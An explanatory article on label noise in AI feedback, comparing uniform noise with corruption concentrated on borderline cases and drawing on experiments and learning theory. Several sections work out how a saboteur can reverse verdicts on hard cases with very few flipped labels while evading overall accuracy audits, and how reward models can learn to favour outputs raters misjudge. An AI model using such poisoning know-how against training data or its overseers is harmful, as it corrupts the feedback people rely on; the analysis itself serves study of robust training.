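# Corrupted feedback on borderline cases, and when it does more damage than uniform noise

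## What are corrupted feedback and borderline cases?

Most AI systems learn partly from judgements. People or other AI systems mark outputs as right or wrong, or pick the better of two, and training pushes the system toward whatever the judges approved. Feedback is corrupted when some of these judgements are wrong, whether by accident or on purpose. A case is borderline when even honest judges come close to an even split on it. The question is whether a fixed number of wrong judgements does more harm when it falls on borderline cases than when it is spread evenly over all cases, and if so, how.

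A language model writes two invalid proofs of the same theorem. Proof A skips its main step and states the conclusion. Proof B reads smoothly, but halfway through it divides by a quantity that can be zero. Ten mathematicians mark each proof valid or invalid. All ten reject A. Six reject B, while the other four miss the division and accept it. If misclicks or bribes reverse two of the rejections on each proof, A still fails by eight votes to two, but B passes by six to four.

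The clean label of a proof is the correct judgement of it, whether or not anyone has recorded it, so both proofs have the clean label "invalid". A corrupted label is a recorded judgement that is wrong, and flipping a label means reversing it. Honest accuracy is the share of judgements that would be right without any corruption, which is 100% on A and 60% on B. In a finished dataset, nobody can tell the four honest mistakes on B from the two bought votes, so studies of annotation error count all six as wrong labels.

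Real graders face much the same task. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with experience of elite mathematics competitions graded 5,062 proofs by language models. About a tenth of the proofs each had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. The team estimated from this that each judge errs about 5% of the time. Most disagreements came from flaws that one judge had overlooked. The 5% figure assumes that judges err equally often on every proof. If all the errors instead fell on a fifth of the proofs, the same rate of agreement would mean that judges got 40% of that fifth wrong, and 8% of proofs overall.

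### From a rating to a trained model

A classifier is a program that gives each case an answer, here "valid" or "invalid". During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the recorded labels as closely as possible. The decision boundary is the set of cases where the answer switches. Because a classifier treats similar cases alike, a wrong label on one proof can also change its answers on similar proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small open model on their corpus of graded proofs. It judged proofs with 88.1% accuracy, close to the 90.8% of GPT-5, the best model they tested.

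Many outputs can't be marked simply right or wrong, so raters compare two and choose the better one. A reward model is trained on these choices to score outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style theory of deep learning, explains that this training amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two scores, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into the probability that a rater prefers one output. The book also says that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach coarse preferences about format or refusals but not subtle truthfulness. Fine distinctions have to come from borderline cases, where the two outputs are nearly equal in quality and raters are least reliable.

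Developers then use the reward model to train a language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. In mathematics and programming, the scoring is often done by a verifier, a program or model that marks outputs right or wrong. Human raters may see none of these new answers. If they had repeatedly missed errors in long calculations earlier, the reward model would overrate long calculations and the language model would learn to write more of them. Such an error is systematic because it depends on a recognisable property of the case, so a learner can predict it, unlike an accidental misclick.

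### Four patterns of corruption

Let x be a case, y its clean label and ỹ its recorded label. The flip probability, ρ(x, y) = P(ỹ ≠ y | x, y), is the chance that the recorded label is wrong for that case. Patterns of label noise differ in what ρ depends on.

| Pattern | Flip probability | With the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | ρ(x, y) = ε, the same everywhere | A faulty web form reverses one rating in twenty, whatever the proof |
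| Class-dependent noise | ρ(x, y) = ε_y, one rate per clean label | Lenient raters pass 10% of invalid proofs and fail 1% of valid ones |
| Instance-dependent noise | ρ(x, y) = ε(x, y), which varies from case to case | Raters miss a hidden division by zero more often than a missing step |
| Targeted corruption | ρ(x, y) = 1 for x in a chosen set S, and 0 elsewhere | A saboteur reverses the ratings of proofs with subtle gaps |

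With K possible answers instead of two, uniform noise gives each wrong answer the probability ε/(K − 1). The corruption budget is the average of ρ over all cases. When a saboteur chooses which labels to corrupt, the budget is the share of labels in S. Comparing two patterns is fair only at equal budgets, because a pattern with more wrong labels can do more damage through their number alone.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) illustrates the middle two rows with animals and X-rays. Annotators may call wolves huskies at a steady rate whatever the photograph looks like, which makes the noise class-dependent. They make more errors on a blurry X-ray than on a sharp one, which makes the noise instance-dependent. The paper's theory requires the flip rates of the two classes to sum to less than one at every x. If the sum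 is exactly one, the recorded label carries no information about the clean label, and if it is above one, the two are negatively correlated. Targeted corruption breaks this condition everywhere in S, so guarantees that depend on it don't apply there. The standard formulas also assume that a single process produces all wrong labels. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) instead lets the noise depend on who did the labelling, including hostile labellers.

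### Real errors follow difficulty

Annotation errors are instance-dependent, since people usually make mistakes because of something in the case, such as blur, an odd phrase or a dense page of algebra. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They paid online workers to label 50,000 images, with three workers per image, then split each class into five clusters of similar-looking pictures. If the noise depended only on class, every photograph of a deer would have the same chance of being mislabeled as a horse. Instead, the error patterns differed between clusters of the same class far more than chance would explain.

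The difference also affected training. Wei and colleagues generated artificial errors that mislabeled each class as each other class at the same rates as the human errors, but without regard to the individual image. A standard network trained on the human labels scored 4 to 9 percentage points lower than one trained on the artificial labels. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 1.2 points, and on CIFAR-10 one noise-resistant training method did slightly better with the human errors. The extra harm in that experiment therefore depended on the dataset and the training method.

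In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 pairs of sentences, each of which four annotators had labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first. The odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on other pairs, while sentence length and shared vocabulary made almost no difference. The factor of nine needs some discounting because the study classed a pair as ambiguous when annotators had accepted more than one label for it. Disagreement therefore helps to define both ambiguity and departure from the consensus.

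Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found an even steeper gradient in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. According to a careful relabelling, 11.1% of its validation labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the images that one common classifier gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the comparison get wrong. Part of this rise occurs because a classifier's answer counts as wrong when it disagrees with the recorded label, so an easy image can look hard if its label is wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Anyone who collects hard cases by looking for persistent failures will therefore also collect many corrupted labels.

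Comparisons show the same gradient. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between two chatbot replies after three days. They picked the same reply 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. That sample is tiny, but *ReFigBench* (2026) has 2,990 human verdicts on pairs of redrawn scientific figures, and its automated judge agreed with 72.4% of them. Among the pairs that the judge had scored almost equally, agreement fell to 46.7%, no better than a coin toss.

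AI labellers also make more errors on harder items, though they are poor at identifying which items are hard. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that error rates rose with self-reported difficulty for six of seven models. The link was weak, partly because the models rated nearly every item as easy.

Clean labels are expensive, so researchers also build benchmarks with planted errors. *NoisywikiHow* (2023), a text-classification benchmark, ranks examples by difficulty and mislabels the hardest ones. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, blur, darken or distort images and have a panel of four classifiers label them. They compared the result with an older benchmark whose errors come from weak labellers classifying undamaged images. Roughly half the labels are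 wrong in both. When the images were damaged with heavy random speckle, the accuracy of plain training was only slightly lower than on the older benchmark, at 60.6% instead of 63.3%. Co-Teaching, a method that sets aside examples the network fits badly, dropped from 65.8% to 44.9%. The panel had labelled many speckled images as frogs, and a network can fit such consistent, plausible errors as easily as correct labels, so a filter that looks for badly fitting labels keeps them.

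### Ambiguous cases and hard-to-judge cases

The word "borderline" covers two situations that look identical in the recorded labels. In an ambiguous case, the right answer is itself close to 50/50. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater deciding whether the remark "Oh, that's just perfect." is offensive, which can't be settled without the context or tone of voice. In a hard-to-judge case, there is a definite right answer, but the judge can barely identify it. For example, Proof B is invalid no matter how many mathematicians accept it.

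Disagreeing with the consensus means something different in each of the two kinds. In the sentence-pair data, annotators reviewed their own labels and explanations after two months. Their odds of rejecting their earlier work were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs than on clear ones, so many of their "errors" were readings they still agreed with. Most disagreements among Dekoninck and colleagues' proof graders, by contrast, arose because one grader had missed a flaw.

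Other proof-grading data suggest that the difficulty lies more in judging the reasoning than the end result. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests AI on research-level mathematics, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. AI judges can do far worse. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) pairs sound formal proofs with flawed ones, and a judge must pick the sound proof in both orders of presentation, so one that always favours the first proof scores zero. Under this rule, language models built for judging were almost perfect when the flaw was obvious, a piece of inserted Python code, but scored between 0 and 2% when elaborate structure camouflaged the bad reasoning.

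To see why the distinction matters, suppose that honest judges split 55 to 45 on a case of each kind. The recorded labels look alike, and a few corrupted ones can reverse the majority on either. Take the ambiguous case first, where "yes" is the right answer for 55% of cases like it. A classifier that answers "yes" is right 55% of the time, and reversing its answer lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points, to 45%. In general, if η is the probability that the clean label is "yes", reversing the better answer lowers accuracy by |2η − 1|, which approaches zero as η approaches one half.

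For the hard-to-judge proof, η is 0 or 1, and the 55% describes only the judges. A classifier that follows the honest majority is right about every such proof, and a reversed one is wrong about every one. On ambiguous cases, the same reversal lowers accuracy only slightly. Theoretical work can blur this distinction. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, use "boundary samples" for cases near the decision boundary whose true labels are uncertain. Proof B may well end up near a classifier's boundary because its labels conflict, but its true label is not uncertain.

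### Five meanings of damage

Whether corruption on borderline cases does more damage also depends on what one counts. At least five quantities go by that name:

1. Loss of average accuracy, over all the cases a model will meet.
2. Loss of accuracy on the borderline cases themselves. If these make up 2% of all cases, failing every one of them costs at most 2 points of average accuracy.
3. The number of wrong labels needed to reverse a verdict. In the opening example, two were enough for proof B, and proof A would have needed six.
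4. Difficulty of detection, by people who recheck labels or by software that looks for labels that fit badly.
5. Bad behaviour after further training, when a language model learns to produce whatever a faulty reward model or verifier overrates.

Studies disagree about borderline cases partly because they measure different quantities on this list. For example, a saboteur who reversed every rating on subtly flawed proofs might barely change the first quantity but ruin the second. The first and fourth differed in a similar way in the benchmark of Islam and colleagues, where plain training lost about 3 points of accuracy and the method that relies on spotting bad labels lost about 21.

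Even average accuracy can rank the two kinds of noise differently depending on when in training it is measured. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained a standard network on images of colon tissue with a nominal noise rate of 50%. At its best point in training, the network reached 93.8% accuracy under uniform noise and 76.6% under instance-dependent noise. Averaged over the last few rounds, uniform noise did more harm, with accuracy of 52.3% against 56.5% under instance-dependent noise. The gap at the best point reflects how believable the wrong labels were, not whether they fell on hard images, because the experiment drew each image's flip rate at random and used the picture only to choose a plausible wrong label.

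## Why does uniform noise average out, and when does it stop?

The network that reached 93.8% accuracy on colon tissue was trained with nominally half its labels wrong. It could still learn because random errors are spread across the wrong labels. Among similar images, these errors reduce the correct label's lead, but it usually remains the most common label, which is enough for a classifier to learn the right answer.

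### Two possible answers

Suppose that cases with features x have the clean label "yes" with probability η, and that uniform noise flips each label with probability ε. A recorded "yes" is either a "yes" that escaped the noise or a "no" that didn't, so its probability is

η̃ = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η).

Subtracting one half from both sides and collecting terms gives

η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½).

The most accurate classifier answers "yes" wherever η exceeds ½. When ε is below ½, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so η̃ exceeds ½ exactly where η does, and a learner that fits the noisy labels well gives the same answers as that classifier. When ε is above ½, the best fit to the noisy labels gives the opposite answer everywhere.

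Uniform noise still increases the number of labels needed. If we score each of n labels on one kind of case as +1 when right and −1 when wrong, noise at rate ε multiplies the expected average by 1 − 2ε, while the random scatter of that average stays close to 1/√n. Keeping the same ratio of average to scatter therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a noise rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

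Borderline cases need most of the extra labels. If honest judges are right 55% of the time, it takes about 400 labels for the majority to be right with 98% probability. Uniform noise of 20% raises the number to about 1,100, and noise of 40% raises it to 10,000. Where honest judges are right 95% of the time, 11 labels are enough at 20% noise and about 120 at 40%. So a dataset of fixed size will have too few labels for its borderline cases first, even though the noise rate is the same for every case.

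Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved a general version of this cost. They define the relative signal strength of a case as (η̃ − ½)/(η − ½), or zero if the noise has reversed the verdict. Under uniform noise the strength is 1 − 2ε everywhere. Now suppose that the strength exceeds some level κ on all but a share δ of cases. A learner that simply ignores the noise, and is flexible enough to represent the best fit to the noisy labels, then has an error rate above the best possible by at most roughly

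δ + (1/κ)√(V/n),

where V measures the learner's flexibility. Halving κ takes four times as many labels to make up, which is the squared cost again. The share δ stays put however large n becomes. More data can repair a weakened signal but not a reversed one, and a nearly matching lower bound means that no other method working from the noisy labels alone can do much better in the worst case.

An actual learner may not find the best classifier under uniform noise. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that it will if its estimates of the label probabilities converge on the true ones as data grow, as those of suitable deep networks do. They credit the two-class result to a 1992 paper by Gábor Lugosi. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a similar result for learners that choose from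 a limited family of classifiers, provided that the penalty used in training has a certain symmetry. Without such a guarantee, the averaging can fail. Priebe and colleagues note that even uniform noise can make AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, perform badly.

It also matters whether valid and invalid proofs are mislabeled at the same rate. Suppose raters pass 30% of invalid proofs but fail only 10% of valid ones. If η is the probability that a proof is valid, most of its recorded labels will be "valid" when 0.9η + 0.3(1 − η) exceeds ½, which means η exceeds one third. Only proofs with a 33% to 50% chance of being valid therefore get the wrong verdict. These are all borderline cases, even though the noise depends only on whether a proof is valid. By the formula that Priebe and colleagues take from Lugosi, a learner that doesn't account for these rates can end up with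 twice the lowest achievable error rate, however much data it has.

### More answers, higher tipping points

With c possible answers, uniform noise splits its wrong labels evenly among c − 1 rivals. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, write the recorded probability m of a class in terms of its clean probability m*:

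m = (1 − cε/(c − 1)) m* + ε/(c − 1).

Uniform noise multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the most probable class stays the most probable until the factor reaches zero. That happens at a noise rate of ε = (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. This tipping point is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

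These high figures depend on the wrong labels being spread across many classes. If they are split equally among only s of the wrong classes, the right label stays the most common until ε reaches s/(s + 1). With only one wrong class, that limit is 50%, no matter how many classes there are in total. Priebe and colleagues found the same limits when they trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, both of which have ten classes. Accuracy declined only slowly until uniform noise neared 90%, but the limit was 50% when every wrong label moved to the next class in the list.

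Much feedback on AI systems has only two possible answers, such as valid or invalid, or reply A or reply B. The wrong labels for an item then all favor the same wrong answer instead of being spread across many, so the experiments with ten or a thousand classes make such feedback look more robust to noise than it is.

### The massive-noise experiments

In the best-known of these experiments, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each. With 100 added per clean image on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 11 of every 101 labels were right, where pure chance would give 10.1. A small network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. With ten random labels per clean one, a larger network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With five per clean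 one on ImageNet, the right class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

Their explanation is that training averages its corrections over a batch of examples, so corrections from random labels roughly cancel while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made training more robust to the noise, and when they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise rose.

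The amount of data needed grew roughly as the inverse square of the right label's lead over each wrong label. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. Over the same range, the lead shrank from 1/11 to 1/51, a factor of 4.64, which is 21.5 when squared.

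Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favored particular wrong classes. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. The noise never depended on the individual image in these experiments, and the team stressed that they had not studied adversaries. *Working with Label Errors in NLP* argues that this whole line of research overstates how robust models are, because studies usually flip labels without regard to the text, whereas human errors often correlate with it.

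The MNIST result later came up in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a forum post written as a play, in which two characters debate whether training on human ratings can produce a trustworthy AI. Doomimir, the pessimist, warns that people who approve of whatever looks good to them will make mistakes, and that training will favour systems that model the approval process. Simplicia, the optimist, replies that networks can learn digits from twenty noisy labels per clean one. She asks why biased ratings shouldn't then cause "a small performance reduction, rather than … death". The play ends without Doomimir answering the point about label noise.

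The digit experiment supports part of Simplicia's case. If raters make a recognisable mistake a fifth of the time, a network that picks the most likely label still gives the right answer, so a predictable error isn't always harmful. But the experiment was designed so that the right label was always the most common. Each correct label came with twenty random ones, and on a ten-class task about two of those are right by chance, so the right class had three labels for every two that each rival had. Doomimir is worried about cases where most raters approve of the wrong thing, and there a network that picks the most common label would reproduce their error. For human feedback, the important questions are whether the recorded majority is wrong on any recognisable kind of case, and how much corruption it takes to make it wrong.

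### The local threshold

A wrong label mainly affects a network's answers on similar cases. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell half as much as it did when the randomly labelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself. Random labels on images of pure static had no appreciable effect. Whether noise averages out therefore depends on whether correct labels are the majority among similar cases.

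Let a be the honest accuracy on some kind of case with two possible answers. Someone picks a share d of its labels without looking at them and replaces them all with wrong ones. The untouched labels are right at the honest rate, so the share of right labels becomes a(1 − d). The majority turns wrong when a(1 − d) falls below one half, which means when

d > 1 − 1/(2a).

A saboteur who sees the labels gains nothing by changing those that are already wrong, so they flip only right ones. Flipping a share d of all labels this way lowers the share of right labels from a to a − d, and the majority becomes wrong when d > a − ½. Random flips do much less damage because they also correct some honest mistakes. At a flip rate of ε, they leave the share of right labels at ½ + (1 − 2ε)(a − ½), which stays above one half for every ε below 50%.

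The table gives the share of a kind's labels that each sort of corruption must exceed to reverse the majority.

| Honest accuracy | Flipping labels at random | Replacing unseen labels with wrong ones | Flipping only right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| 77% | 50% | 35% | 27% |
| 60% | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 55% | 50% | 9% | 5% |

When everyone judges correctly, random flips do as much damage as flips aimed at right labels, because every label is right. When only 55% of judgments are correct, 100 random flips spoil about 55 right labels and repair about 45 wrong ones, for a net loss of about ten right labels, whereas 100 flips aimed at right labels lose all 100. Corruption therefore easily overturns borderline verdicts only when it consistently pushes toward the wrong answer.

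### 150 labels out of 10,000

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 ratings of proofs. Of these, 9,000 are of easy proofs, where honest ratings are right 95% of the time. The other 1,000 are of invalid proofs with a hidden division by zero, where honest ratings are right 55% of the time. Before any corruption, 8,550 of the easy ratings and 550 of the hard ones are right, or 91.0% of the total.

Suppose someone replaces 150 ratings with wrong ones. If the 150 are spread evenly, 135 land on easy proofs and 15 on hard ones. The share of right labels drops to 93.6% on the easy proofs and 54.2% on the hard ones, and no majority changes. If all 150 land on hard proofs, they make up 15% of the ratings there, well above the 9% threshold. The share of right labels on hard proofs drops to 46.8%, so the majority verdict becomes "valid". A learner that pools the hard proofs and follows the majority goes from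 being right about all of them to being wrong about all of them. If new proofs arrive in the same mix, its average accuracy drops from 100% to 90%.

| | Right labels, easy proofs | Right labels, hard proofs | Right labels, overall | Verdict on hard proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 95.0% | 55.0% | 91.0% | Invalid (right) |
| 150 spread evenly | 93.6% | 54.2% | 89.6% | Invalid (right) |
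| 150 on hard proofs | 95.0% | 46.8% | 90.2% | Valid (wrong) |

The harmless pattern lowers overall label accuracy more than the harmful one because nearly all the evenly spread replacements overwrite correct labels, while 45% of those on the hard proofs overwrite labels that were already wrong. An auditor who looked only at overall label accuracy would therefore rate the dataset with the reversed verdict as the better of the two corrupted ones. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* similarly argues that, even with a perfectly specified model of the noise, a developer can train a model that performs well on average and still not know which people it misjudges.

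The attack also replaces more labels than it needs to. Replacing 91 labels without seeing them would have been enough, or 51 if the saboteur could see which were right. Reversing the verdicts on the easy proofs would take more than 4,200 labels.

The size of the loss depends on how hard the cases are to judge. If they were ambiguous at the same 55%, reversing the verdict would lower average accuracy by one percentage point instead of ten.

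### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the learner pools the 1,000 hard proofs and gives them all a single answer. A learner that draws finer distinctions may lose less. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half of these proofs and 20% on the other half, which also averages 55%. Corrupting 15% of the labels on the better-judged half leaves 76.5% of them right, so a learner that can tell the halves apart still learns the right answer there. It learns the wrong answer on the other half, but it would have done so without the corruption.

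Drawing coarser distinctions can also protect a learner. If it treats a hidden division by zero the same as an obvious one, it learns from the corrupted labels together with a larger number of correct ones, and applies the correct verdict from the easy proofs to the hard ones. The full damage occurs only when the learner can tell hard proofs from easy ones but can't tell the hard proofs apart from each other.

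All 150 replacements also push the vote in the same direction. If someone instead flipped 15% of the hard labels at random, the share of right labels would drop only to 53.5%, and the majority would hold. The right answer would also be harder to overturn if there were more possible answers. Suppose the judges were choosing among ten diagnoses of what is wrong with a proof, and their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. The right diagnosis would still win easily with 46.8% of the labels, because each wrong one would get only about 6%. To be efficient, corruption would have to favour a single wrong diagnosis.

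Finally, the thresholds apply only when there are enough labels for the true majority to show. With only 21 labels for a kind of case, honest judges who are right 55% of the time produce the wrong majority about a third of the time, even without corruption. Corrupting 15% of those labels raises the risk to roughly 62%. For rarely seen kinds of case, corruption therefore makes a wrong verdict more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the lack of data is partly to blame.

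### Spread and concentrated noise in trained networks

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, tested whether networks follow local majorities. They compared networks with the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the training examples most similar to a new case and gives the most common label among them. Suppose there are two classes, and a case has 21 neighbours that all share one clean label. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, the majority changes in about one neighbourhood in 1,000. At 40%, it changes in 17% of neighbourhoods. Drory and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for any number of classes, and its predictions closely matched the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

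Neural networks behaved similarly. A trained network tended to give each class a probability that matched its share of the labels on similar training images. Under uniform noise, the right class received a probability of about the fraction of those images still labeled correctly, and the other classes split the rest evenly. A network's confidence therefore falls gradually as wrong labels accumulate, but its answer stays the same until a wrong label becomes more common than the right one.

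To concentrate the noise, the team used the internal representations of a network trained on clean data to divide each class into clusters of similar images. In each class, they then gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. On MNIST, a network trained with 20% of its labels randomly wrong still classified nearly 100% of new digits correctly. When the 20% was concentrated in clusters, accuracy dropped to about 80%. The network misclassified new digits that resembled a corrupted cluster, and other digits were unaffected, so accuracy fell by about the share of labels that were corrupted.

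Judging by the threshold, that attack was inefficient. Almost all MNIST labels are correct, so wrong labels on slightly more than half of a cluster should be enough to reverse it. The same budget could then reverse nearly twice as many clusters and lower accuracy by up to 40 points. One corrupted label can reverse the verdict on up to 1/d cases, where d is the threshold for that kind. For unseen labels, that maximum is two cases when honest accuracy is 100% and eleven when it is 55%.

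This comparison is good evidence that concentrating wrong labels does more harm than spreading them out. But the clusters were groups of similar images from anywhere within a class, many of them presumably easy to recognise, so the experiment doesn't show whether wrong labels do more harm near the decision boundary than far from it. Oyen and colleagues tested that directly.

Drory and colleagues also used early stopping, ending training once accuracy on held-out images stopped improving. They considered this especially important because a network that trains for longer can memorise individual wrong labels. It then no longer pools similar cases, so random errors no longer cancel. This may explain why, under uniform noise, the network trained on colon tissue did so much worse in its last few rounds than at its best point.

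## What does theory say when the noise depends on the example?

A learner that pools similar cases goes wrong when corruption changes the majority label among them. Learning theorists ask more broadly how well any learner can do if an adversary decides where the wrong labels fall. The answer depends on how much freedom the adversary has. The table lists five standard models, starting with the most restricted adversary. Here ρ(x) is the chance that noise flips the label of a case with features x, r is the upper limit on that chance, and B is the corruption budget.

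| Model | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | ρ(x) = r < ½ | Noise flips every label with the same probability |
| Massart noise | ρ(x) ≤ r < ½ | The adversary sets a flip rate for each case, up to a ceiling |
| Tsybakov noise | P(½ − ρ(x) ≤ t) ≤ C·tᵃ for all t > 0 | Flip rates may approach one half, but only on a few cases |
| Malicious noise | With probability B, (x, y) becomes any (x′, y′) | Chance picks the examples, and the adversary rewrites both case and label |
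| Targeted poisoning | Any share B of the examples becomes anything | The adversary picks the examples too, and aims at one known test case |

Uniform noise is also called random classification noise. Most of the theory concerns halfspaces, which are classifiers that split the data with a straight line (or a flat surface in higher dimensions) and give one answer on each side. The last layer of a two-class neural network is a halfspace in the network's internal features.

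### Massart noise

Massart's condition lets the error rate vary between examples as long as it never exceeds a ceiling below 50%. Raters who misjudge 5% of easy proofs and 45% of proofs with a hidden division by zero meet the condition with a ceiling of 45%. If someone then replaces a tenth of the labels on the hard proofs with wrong ones, most labels on those proofs will be wrong and the condition fails.

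Below that threshold, enough data will reveal the best classifier. The amount needed depends on the VC dimension V, the largest number of cases that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. V is 3 for straight lines in a plane, because a line can split three points in all eight ways (unless they lie in a row) but can't split any four points in all sixteen. About V/s² labels are enough to come within s of the lowest possible error, according to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020). That result ignores computing time. Finding the line with the fewest training errors can take impractically long, so practical methods use a penalty that is easier to minimise, and Massart noise can mislead those methods.

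### How the hinge loss fails

A common penalty is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ). The label y is +1 or −1, w·x measures how far the case lies from the line and on which side, and τ sets the scale. The loss is zero for a case well inside the correct side and grows with distance on the wrong side, so a wrong label far from the line adds much more loss than one beside it.

Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, built a counterexample from cases spread evenly over a disc. The true line and a rival line cross at the centre at a small angle, and they disagree only in the two thin wedges between them. The adversary flips labels with probability r in the wedges and, outside them, wherever cases are nearer the rival line than the true one. All other labels are left clean. Since most of the wrong labels lie closer to the rival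 line, the rival receives a smaller penalty for them. For any ceiling r above zero, some angle gives the rival a lower overall penalty than the true line, and more data will not correct the mistake.

If the noise had the same rate everywhere on the disc, tilting the line left or right would give the same loss, and because the hinge loss is convex, no tilt could have a lower loss than the true line. But on some other datasets that a line separates perfectly, any amount of uniform noise reduces a line fitted with a loss like the hinge loss to random guessing, according to a 2010 theorem by Long and Servedio cited in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* by van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson. A strong penalty on large weights prevents this, as does a class of classifiers rich enough to contain the best one.

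A simpler method shows how much placement matters. It multiplies each case's position by its label, averages the results, and draws the line at right angles to that average. With enough data from a round distribution, it finds the true line under uniform noise at any rate below 50%. If the adversary instead flips a fraction r = 20% of the labels in two opposite quarters of the plane and none elsewhere, 10% of all labels are wrong. By the formula that Awasthi and colleagues derive, the line then turns by arctan(r/(1 − r)), or 14 degrees, and misclassifies 7.8% of cases.

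The damage comes from the lopsided placement of the noise, not from its closeness to the boundary, because the noisy quarters contain cases at every distance from the true line. Closeness helps the algorithm that Awasthi and colleagues propose, which refits the line repeatedly, each time using only cases in a narrower band around its current guess. Wrong labels inside the band are close to the line, so they add little to the hinge loss. Their proof requires a flip rate below two in a million, but Diakonikolas and Kane list later algorithms that reach the optimum under other well-behaved distributions.

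### What efficient learners can't guarantee

*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for arbitrary data, with an error rate at most slightly above the noise ceiling r. Before then, no known efficient method was guaranteed to get below 49% error, even with a ceiling of 1%.

The ceiling can be far above the actual share of wrong labels. Suppose noise flips 40% of the labels on 1% of cases and none elsewhere. Then only 0.4% of all labels are wrong, so the true halfspace has an error rate of 0.4%, but the algorithm only guarantees an error rate of about 40%.

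No efficient method is likely to guarantee much better. Diakonikolas and Kane proved that, in high dimensions, statistical-query algorithms can't guarantee an error below a constant multiple of r, even when the best halfspace is almost perfect. These algorithms use the data only through averages, as most known methods do. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raised the limit to r itself and showed that it holds even when the overwhelming majority of examples are noise-free. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) extended the constant-multiple version to all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that Learning with Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is hard enough.

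Under uniform noise with the same 0.4% budget, efficient algorithms reach the optimum. These theorems are therefore strong evidence that uneven noise can be worse than uniform noise at an equal budget. But they don't single out borderline cases, and their adversary also chooses how the features are distributed.

When the features follow a Gaussian distribution, learners can do better. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) describes an algorithm that tests the data and, if they pass, returns a halfspace with close to the lowest possible error. The number of examples it needs is the dimension raised to a power that includes the factor 1/(1 − 2r)², which is 100 if raters are right only 55% of the time on the noisiest cases.

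### Tsybakov noise

Massart's ceiling implies that the probability of a proof being labeled "valid" jumps at the boundary. With a ceiling of 45%, that probability is at most 45% on one side and at least 55% on the other. More plausibly, raters' accuracy falls gradually to 50% as cases get closer to the boundary. Tsybakov's condition allows this but limits the share of cases where accuracy is near 50%. With a = 1, for example, the limit on the share of cases where accuracy is within t of 50% is proportional to t.

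Because of these nearly even cases, the last gains in accuracy take many more labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the number needed by a learner that can choose which cases to have labelled. Under Massart noise, the number grows as 1/(½ − r)² and hardly depends on the target accuracy. Under Tsybakov noise, coming within s of the lowest possible error takes about s^(−2/(1+a)) labels. With a = 1, making s ten times smaller takes ten times as many labels, because the learner has to settle cases that are even closer to evenly split.

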